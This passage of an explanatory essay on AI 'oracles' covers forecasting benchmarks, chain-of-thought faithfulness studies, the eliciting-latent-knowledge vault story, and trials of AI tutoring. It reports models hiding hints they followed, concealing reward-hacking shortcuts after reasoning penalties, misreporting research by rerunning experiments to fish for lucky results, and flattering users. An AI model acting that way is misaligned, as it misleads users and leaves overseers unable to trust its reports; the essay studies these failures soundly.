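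The simulated cases don't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will receive their normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so researchers can compare its assessments with the physicians'.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting is one of the fairest tests of an oracle. Nobody knows the answers when the system makes its forecasts, so it can't have memorised them, and the scoring penalises misplaced confidence. The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

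In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasters, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, scored 0.081, where lower is better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports these scores and notes that the models had already overtaken the average member of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since concluded that the gap has probably closed.

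One objection to that conclusion is that many of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. *The copier line* compares each of 527 forecasters with a program that repeats the price, and finds that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. A system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions without knowing much about the events. It would still be a reliable source of probabilities, but only while people were betting on the answer.

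The forecasting site Metaculus also runs contests open to people and bots. In its spring 2026 cup, the leading bot that *AI forecasting in 2026* follows came 33rd out of 1,130. However, most people answered only a few of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of them. But by September, AFP reported, AI systems had taken the top two places in the summer cup, which no AI had won before.

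Metaculus makes a more careful comparison between its ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. These have clear answers within months. It is harder to say how well the same bots would forecast the effects of a new law over 20 years.

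### Why a high average isn't enough

The models now do better than most people on questions that can be fully written down and where wide reading helps, such as difficult diagnoses. They forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best people do. They are still less dependable at reading and counting what is in a picture, and at giving the same answer to a question when asked it again.

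This pattern of strengths would be very odd in a person. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly count coffee mugs, so patients can reasonably infer from the doctor's expertise that he or she can handle simpler tasks too. The same inference fails for an AI system, so its users need to know how it performs on the kind of question they are asking, rather than its average performance across many kinds.

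Two systems with the same average accuracy can also differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose each answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The first gives 90% confidence for every answer. The second gives 99% confidence for 800 answers and 54% for the other 200. Both are perfectly calibrated. But 92 of the second system's 100 errors are among the 200 answers with 54% confidence, so its users could catch those errors by checking only 200 answers. Users of the first system would have to check about 920 answers to catch as many.

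The remaining errors are more serious when many people use the same oracle. A doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague with different training may notice it. But millions of people who consult one oracle may all get the same wrong answer, and asking it for a second opinion won't help.

### What a system would have to show

A convincing test would use new questions whose answers become known only later, with the penalty for errors announced in advance. For each subject, the testers would report right, wrong and declined answers separately and compare the stated confidence with the results. They would also ask each question in several forms. If the test compares AI systems with people, those people should include specialists working with their usual tools and colleagues.

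The test would need to be large. If a system answers $n$ independent questions without error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. To establish an error rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 correct answers with no errors. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions, the number in Humanity's First Exam, would show only that the rate was below about one in 180.

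Such a result would apply only to questions like the ones in the test. People will want to ask an oracle about unsettled questions, where no one can count the errors for years, if ever. The best available evidence of reliability on those questions would be that the system's confidence stays accurate as questions get harder, and that it declines to answer more of them as it reaches the limits of its knowledge. A system that was equally confident about everything would not meet this standard, even if most of its answers were right.

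## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had reached 95. It described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the network, they found shortcuts that the model's explanation had left out. These resembled a lookup table, and one was for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

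Carrying the one explains why 36 + 59 = 95, but the network didn't get the answer that way, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. This matters more when answers can be wrong, because someone who believed the model's explanation would look for mistakes in the carrying and not in the shortcuts the network used.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to argue against treating a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as a record of how it reached the answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A faithful explanation can leave out most of the network's arithmetic, just as a driver can explain a wrong turn without describing how their muscles moved.

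The account of the addition contains no inconsistency, but in some other cases a careful reader can spot the problem. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. Following the written steps would give a different perimeter, so something else must have produced the model's answer.

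### The hint test

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a network by planting a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. The score is

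$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

In a 2025 Anthropic study of two models trained to reason at length before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would produce 4.

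Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose developers let anyone download them. They answered 498 questions, each with six kinds of hint, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, scored 89.9% and the worst, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, 39.7%. Larger models did not score consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

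| What the hint said | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' explanations disclosed apparent cheating more often than deference to an expert or to the models' own past answers. The reverse would be better for an oracle, since users are much more likely to mention what they or their doctor already think than to supply a stolen answer key.

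These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge, another language model, accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. A second way of judging the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. Concluding that every model concealed some influences is therefore safer than ranking the models.

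The test can also make a model look less faithful than it is, a warning that Barez and colleagues repeat from other researchers. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 150 times, but 30 of those switches would have happened by chance without the hint. A perfectly faithful model would mention the hint in the other 120 cases and score only 80%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance, and by counting only cases where the model was right before it saw the hint.

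Users may learn less than the researchers do, because many products show only the final answer. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where models followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers. Word searches are crude, and some of the words, such as "source" and "consistent", could easily appear for other reasons. Still, a gap this wide suggests that models often leave the real reason out of their answers.

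### When the written reasoning does some work

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the reasoning short, remove a step or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model had probably already reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer, which other researchers call "performative" reasoning.

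*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews studies finding that written reasoning influences the answer more on problems that take a lot of computation and in models trained specifically to reason. This makes sense, because a model that can't solve a problem internally has to rely on its written reasoning.

People would mostly ask an oracle questions that they find hard, but this effect depends on whether the question is hard for the model. As models improve, they will be able to answer more of these questions without working through them first. The explanations could then play no part in producing the answers, even though readers rely on explanations most for questions they find hard.

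### The guarded diamond

A planted hint works as a test because the experimenter knows the real reason for the system's answer. When a system knows more than its examiners, there may be nobody who knows the real reason. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a diamond in a vault.

An AI system runs the vault's locks, sensors and other machinery. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans, and people approve those whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would still look good.

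To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the trick. So the owners add a second part, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. The first, a "direct translator", translates the predictor's inferences into human terms. The second, a "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that belief.

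| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the third case, which is missing from the training examples because the people labelling them would not have noticed the theft. If such a case were included by mistake, they would label it "Yes", and training would count the direct translator's honest answer as an error. With five such mislabelled cases in 1,000 examples, the direct translator would score 99.5% and the human simulator 100%.

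Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than a machine can find ways to fool them. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because a human simulator doesn't use anything the predictor has worked out beyond the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state to pick at random among the situations that would fit the footage, so its answers would change with that state but still be unreliable.

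The same thing could happen with an oracle that explains medicine or economics. If experts rated its explanations, it might learn to give explanations that experts find convincing, which would usually be right but would fail when the experts were wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, someone asks such a model for a superintelligent insight and gets the answer "All problems are caused by your outgroup."

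The story doesn't show that real systems become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be more natural to learn, but they looked for a method that would work even if it wasn't. Five years later, the problem is still unsolved in general.

### LawZero's partial answer

LawZero's design has a version of this problem, since its Predictor might treat "the compound works" as meaning "well-informed people believe the compound works". Bengio and colleagues respond partly by requiring the prediction to depend on the stated reasons, so the probabilities that the Predictor gives to the Explainer's statements are used to calculate the answer.

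Suppose the Predictor's immediate answer is a 95% chance that the diamond is on its pedestal. The Explainer then proposes "Someone has tampered with the camera". The Predictor gives this a 60% probability, and puts the chance that the diamond is there at 5% if the camera has been tampered with and 95% if it hasn't. The reasoned answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 41%. Training penalises the mismatch between 95% and 41%, which discourages the system from rating tampering as likely while still reporting that the diamond is almost certainly there.

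Readers could also use the numbers to spot padding. If the Explainer gave "The guard is experienced" as a reason, but the chance stayed at 95% whether or not that was true, the two figures would show that the guard's experience had played no part. An assistant's written reasoning doesn't include such figures.

However, the requirement makes the stated reasons count without ensuring that they are complete. If the Explainer never mentioned the camera, the guard's experience and the 95% would still be consistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues expect knowledge that can be put into words to show up when the Explainer generates enough explanations, though this is still untested. They acknowledge that a network could also hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, which the explanations would miss. Their safety argument doesn't require a full solution, but an oracle that is supposed to tell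 people why it believes something would need to come closer to one.

### Training that rewards the wrong reasons

Sycophancy arises because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs, and training then makes agreement more likely. Young cites a study in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. Bengio and colleagues warn that sycophancy can harm psychologically vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs.

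Sycophancy damages explanations as well as answers. If an assistant changes its answer because the user seemed to want it to, the faithful explanation is "because you seemed to want a different answer", but raters would probably score that lower than an argument for the user's view. Raters see only the stated reasons, so they reward reasons that sound right, whether or not those reasons affected the answer.

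Automatic grading can have a similar effect. According to Young's summary of Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Penalising bad reasoning may make a model's stated reasons less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run in which Google did this by accident. The run didn't contribute to any product. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which were ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to passages from the report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

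Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It was one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

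Models can also misrepresent longer pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that neither model came close to the recent human method Epoch used for comparison, but that both wrote up their work as a success. Both had rerun almost identical experiments and benefited from the luckiest results, which can easily make a useless method look good. If chance moves the score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points above the true value.

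In its working notes, Claude Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups explained in detail how the new methods worked, although those methods did little. Both also barely acknowledged the earlier research they drew on. The write-ups misled by omission, but Owen and Bye note that they weren't directly untrue. Many of the answers in Young's companion study misled in the same way.

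It is unclear whether this is deception. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* found that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, just a remark about summarising what they have done. Models that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, which might reflect a general habit of producing whatever sounds plausible. The reader is misled either way, and a monitor that searches the reasoning for bad intentions would find nothing in such cases.

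### Whether readers can tell the difference

If people could recognise misleading explanations, unfaithful ones would do less harm. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested this with 1,192 people, who rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict on them. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because". For the deceptive explanations, it had to justify the wrong verdict.

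"Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation" bases its conclusion on an experiment with explanations written by GPT-3. The experiment measured what people believed and didn't ask them to identify the deceptive explanations, so a warning might have reduced the effect. But the effect could be larger with current models, which write far more persuasively than GPT-3.

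Those explanations were false, so a reader could have caught them by checking the facts. But an unfaithful explanation can be accurate about its subject, like the account of carrying the one, and fact-checking won't reveal that the model reached its answer another way. Researchers also trust such explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 217 of them relied on it as a true account of how a model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

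### What researchers can check inside a model

The evidence about the sum and the trigonometry problem came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In such cases, researchers can trace which internal features contributed to an answer and compare them with the model's own explanation. But these are single answers to short questions, and tracing them requires expert work.

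In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether more automatic tools can explain ordinary behaviour. They first used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in language models and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, saying it would return numbers from 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts, down from 26 of 30. The edit showed, without any inspection of the network's internals, that the misleading names had caused the mistake.

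Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read a network's internal activity and describe it in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but in cases where the feature caused the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included that causal link only 0.6% of the time.

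The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model. Behaviour that arises naturally seems harder to explain. The result is limited because the main tests covered two fairly small models and the tools could only read the networks' internal activity. Researchers who can also alter that activity, as in the Othello experiments, get much stronger evidence about causes.

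Another approach is to train models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, the skill carried over to kinds of prompts that the training had not covered. Teaching models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

### Passing a fair test of faithfulness

A high score on the hint test would not be enough to show that a model's stated reasons are the real ones. A model that cited every hint as a reason for its answer would score 100%, although about 70% of the hints in Young's experiment didn't produce a switch to the suggested answer. Examiners would therefore also have to check that a system leaves out influences that made no difference. They would need to check the explanation users receive as well as the reasoning behind it.

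The influences should be ones the developers haven't trained the system to report. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on more ordinary questions.

A more demanding test would measure whether the explanation helps people predict the system's behavior. One group would see a question and the system's answer, and another would also see its explanation. Both would then predict how the answer would change if the examiners altered the question. If the explanation is faithful and complete, the second group should do clearly better, including on changes that the explanation implies won't matter.

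None of this would rule out a human simulator. To do that, examiners would need cases where they know the truth but the people who label the training answers don't, such as a staged theft with faked footage. If the system still reported the theft, it would show that it can contradict what the labelers believe. The examiners could repeat this with many kinds of trick, but only those they had thought of.

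## Whether people learn more from AI explanations than from human ones

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by carrying the one, which was not the method it had used, but a child could still learn to add from that explanation. Checking whether an explanation matches what the model did therefore can't show whether people learn more from AI explanations than from human ones, so researchers have to test what people learn.

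### Measuring what an explanation adds

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning machines partly by what they do for people. By his standards, a weak learner gets better at a task with more data, and a strong learner also puts what it has learned into a form people can read. An "ultra-strong" learner must also make people better at the task.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express this last standard as a number, the explanatory effect:

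$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the average score people get on new problems after briefly studying only examples, and $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score similar people get after studying the machine's explanation. Neither group may look back at what it studied.

Suppose pupils who study examples alone score 0.55 on new problems, those who read an AI system's explanation score 0.62, and those who hear a teacher's explanation score 0.66. The explanatory effect is 0.07 for the AI system and 0.11 for the teacher. The AI system meets Michie's standard because its explanation raises scores above those from examples alone, but it raises them less than the teacher's does.

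Measuring the effect of the AI explanation requires the group that studies alone. If all the pupils had scored 0.40 before the lesson, a before-and-after test would show a gain of 0.22 with the explanation, but pupils would have gained 0.15 of that without it. Ai and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations did harm because following them took more effort than solving the problem.

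Small trials can't reliably detect a gap like the one between 0.62 and 0.66. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of mathematics hints, had 274 participants split among several groups and four subjects. ChatGPT's hints led to larger gains than human-written ones in every subject, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Despite its title, the study doesn't show that the two kinds of help are equivalent.

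### Highly rated explanations that didn't teach

Ai and colleagues tried to teach people a strategy for finding faults. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty part and had to choose the first test to run. The best test halves the number of parts that could be faulty. With eight such parts, a test that rules out four of them, whatever its result, gives one bit of information, while a test that checks a single part gives only 0.54 bits on average. Participants scored points according to how much information their chosen test would give. They then faced two kinds of problem that the lesson hadn't covered but where the same strategy works: finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

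A program first learned the strategy as a set of formal rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. Three language models rated these explanations above ones that a model wrote without help, and above hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. The researchers then checked the highest-rated explanations for mistakes and chose one for each part of the lesson.

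Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised with feedback but no explanation, 62 also got the AI explanations, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem, so even the experts' explanations had no detectable effect overall.

The experts' explanations did help the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. They scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuits with an expert's explanation than without one, while the AI explanations gave them no advantage. Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so the result needs confirming in another trial. They suggest that the AI explanations were too long for the task, since the experts had written little more than the rule for choosing a test. This is plausible, but the two sets of explanations differed in other ways.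 The language models also date from early 2025 or before.

AI judges' ratings did not predict what people would learn. This is a reason for caution about Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment, which relied mostly on a language model's grades.

### Getting an answer right and learning how to

The law-school test study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seems to contradict Ai and colleagues, because people did much better with a language model's explanations than with an expert's. Eighty university students each answered ten questions after seeing an AI system's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six of those answers were right and four were wrong.

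| What students saw with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers they accepted | Wrong AI answers they corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students with AI explanations beat the AI system's own accuracy of 60%. They scored 17 points higher than the group with expert explanations. The AI explanations helped mainly by persuading students to accept more of the correct answers, which accounted for about 12.5 of those points. The other 4.5 came from correcting more of the wrong answers.

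The advantage also disappeared when the same researchers used visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation didn't improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%, but it made them more confident. Explanations in words may be better suited to verbal questions than to visual ones.

The study didn't give participants new problems to solve, so it couldn't measure whether they learned from the explanations. People can follow an argument well enough to decide whether to accept its answer, yet be unable to solve a similar problem a week later, because that requires them to remember the method, recognise that it applies and carry it out.

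Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, showed that a chatbot can help pupils without teaching them. The trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and the rest practised without AI. All then took a test without AI.

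| Chatbot | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later test grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils whose chatbot gave hints did only as well on the test as those who had practised alone. That chatbot therefore had about zero effect on learning, although its users had more than doubled their practice grades. The ordinary chatbot had a negative effect because pupils used it as a "crutch", as Bastani and colleagues put it. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would be at least as easy to copy from.

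### AI tutors against classes and human tutors

Students in a Harvard physics course did far better with an AI tutor than in class. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) followed 194 students as they studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. Half studied the first topic at home with the AI tutor while the rest went to class, and they swapped for the second. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback.

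The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the AI tutor. The gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students spent a median of 49 minutes on the session, compared with about 60 in class. After adjusting for students' earlier results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimated the advantage at 0.63 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 74th percentile. In the abstract of the journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), "more than twice as much" was changed to "significantly more".

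The result is impressive, but it compares one-to-one teaching with a class, and students might also have learned more from a human tutor than from the class. Some of the explaining was also human, because Kestin and colleagues didn't trust GPT-4 to solve the problems and gave it complete step-by-step solutions. They also had the AI tutor take students through each problem one part at a time and, according to KQED, encourage them to try before it revealed an answer.

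*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, compared AI tutoring with human tutoring among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question on a mathematics topic wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, and a person checked each of LearnLM's messages before it went out.

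| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got that question or a similar one right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors outperformed a written hint by 26 points on the same question, but by less than 5 on the next topic. Testing only on the same question would have greatly exaggerated how much tutoring teaches. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They edited or rewrote the rest, so the trial compared human tutors with and without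 an AI assistant.

In summer 2026, a much larger trial compared unsupervised AI tutors with human ones. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Participants took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a tutor, and then took another test without help. Some had a human tutor on a video call, and others typed to one of 13 AI tutors, which were general-purpose language models with simple instructions. A comparison group instead watched videos unrelated to the exam.

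People with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two extra questions. They improved by 0.58 points less than people with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Even a 2.18-point shortfall would be only about a third of what tutoring added. Northcutt and colleagues had counted differences of up to 4.09 points as equivalent, and the AI tutors met this standard overall and in mathematics, but not in the verbal section. One small model, Gemma 4 31B, also met it on its own and cost about seven cents a session, compared with the researchers' assumed rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

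In five of the seven subject areas, the best AI tutor produced larger average gains than the human tutors did. But the researchers picked it from 13 AI tutors after seeing the results, so some of its lead would be luck. The trial supports the claim that AI tutors roughly match human ones at an hour of exam preparation, at least in mathematics, but not the claim that they are better.

The study also doesn't measure the effect of the explanations themselves, because nobody spent the hour on practice questions alone. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters because practice alone worked as well as the better chatbot in the Turkish trial, and Khanmigo added no benefit to practice exercises in Tennessee. Handshake AI funded the study, and its own researchers ran it.

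Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, combine the trials of AI in mathematics teaching and update the result every two months. In November 2026, they had 37 studies with 6,061 participants. On average, the groups with AI scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than those without it, but the size of the advantage depended on what the AI was added to or replaced:

- **A teacher with AI against a teacher alone:** 0.68 standard deviations higher, from 27 studies.
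- **AI without a teacher against neither:** 0.21 higher, from 8 studies.
- **AI in place of a teacher:** 0.09 higher, from 4 studies.

The comparison group for the last figure had a teacher, so the figure means that AI did about as well as the teacher. Its 95% interval runs from −0.35 to 0.52, which is wide enough to include a clear advantage for either one. The large figure for teachers with AI is some of the best evidence that the two work well together. However, 17 of the 37 studies did not assign people at random, and the 12 that randomly assigned individual learners found a smaller average effect of 0.35.

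### What a model knows and what its users gain

Most people will consult an oracle without a teacher or a carefully designed lesson. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested how much a model's medical knowledge helps people who use it this way. The study gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the rest could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

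The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models were right about what care to seek 56.3% of the time, and the people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time. People using the models did not do better on either question than people without them.

Knowledge can get lost at two points in such a conversation. People often left out details the model needed, and when it did mention the right condition, they didn't always choose it over the other suggestions. Suppose a model recognises a condition 95% of the time from a full description, users give enough detail in 70% of conversations, and they accept the right suggestion half the time when the model offers it. Only about a third of users would get the right answer.

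All three models are old, and a newer one might ask better questions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for instance, chooses which questions to ask. But Microsoft's simulation answers them from a complete case file, and a real patient may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning. An oracle's score when researchers question it directly is therefore a poor guide to how much the public would gain from it.

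### Length, timing and effort

Ai and colleagues' trial suggests that a short explanation can teach better than a thorough one when the rule to learn is short. Raters tend to prefer longer explanations, so training AI on their ratings could easily make explanations worse for learners. No single length can be right for everyone, though. The experts' brief explanations helped only people already doing well, and a beginner might need the omitted steps.

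Timing matters too. When the tutors in the British schools edited LearnLM's messages, their most common reason was to change the pace (44.3% of edits). LearnLM kept asking pupils to reflect on answers they had already understood, which frustrated them. In *StudentBench*, the AI tutors took between 2 and 31 seconds to reply. Students in the mathematics sessions sent more messages to faster tutors, those who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right improved more. These are only correlations, and Northcutt and colleagues did not find them in the verbal sessions. But they might explain why some models taught well even though expert tutors had ranked their lesson plans low.

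The best-supported difference is how much work the learner still has to do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, and nearly all who did used ChatGPT. The others had the web, a library and the same introductory reading. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

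Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since the gain fell by nearly half when Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the test rules. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Contractor and Reyes also compared AI explanations with reading and searching, which are easier to beat than a good teacher.

Contractor and Reyes then read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% had it explain things and 9% had it do the writing, while most of the rest did both. The students who delegated the writing handed in much better essays, 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, that advantage was gone. Those who had asked for explanations still did somewhat better on the test. Only six or seven students delegated all the writing, and students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this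 comparison is weak on its own.

Experiments that assign people to different ways of using the same AI provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Each steered some learners towards doing more of the work themselves, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two showed no clear difference.

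Many learners choose the easier way when left to themselves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning website and concluded that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so other changes over the same years may partly explain the results. It also cites three experiments in which people did better in mathematics and reading with AI help, but were less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it.

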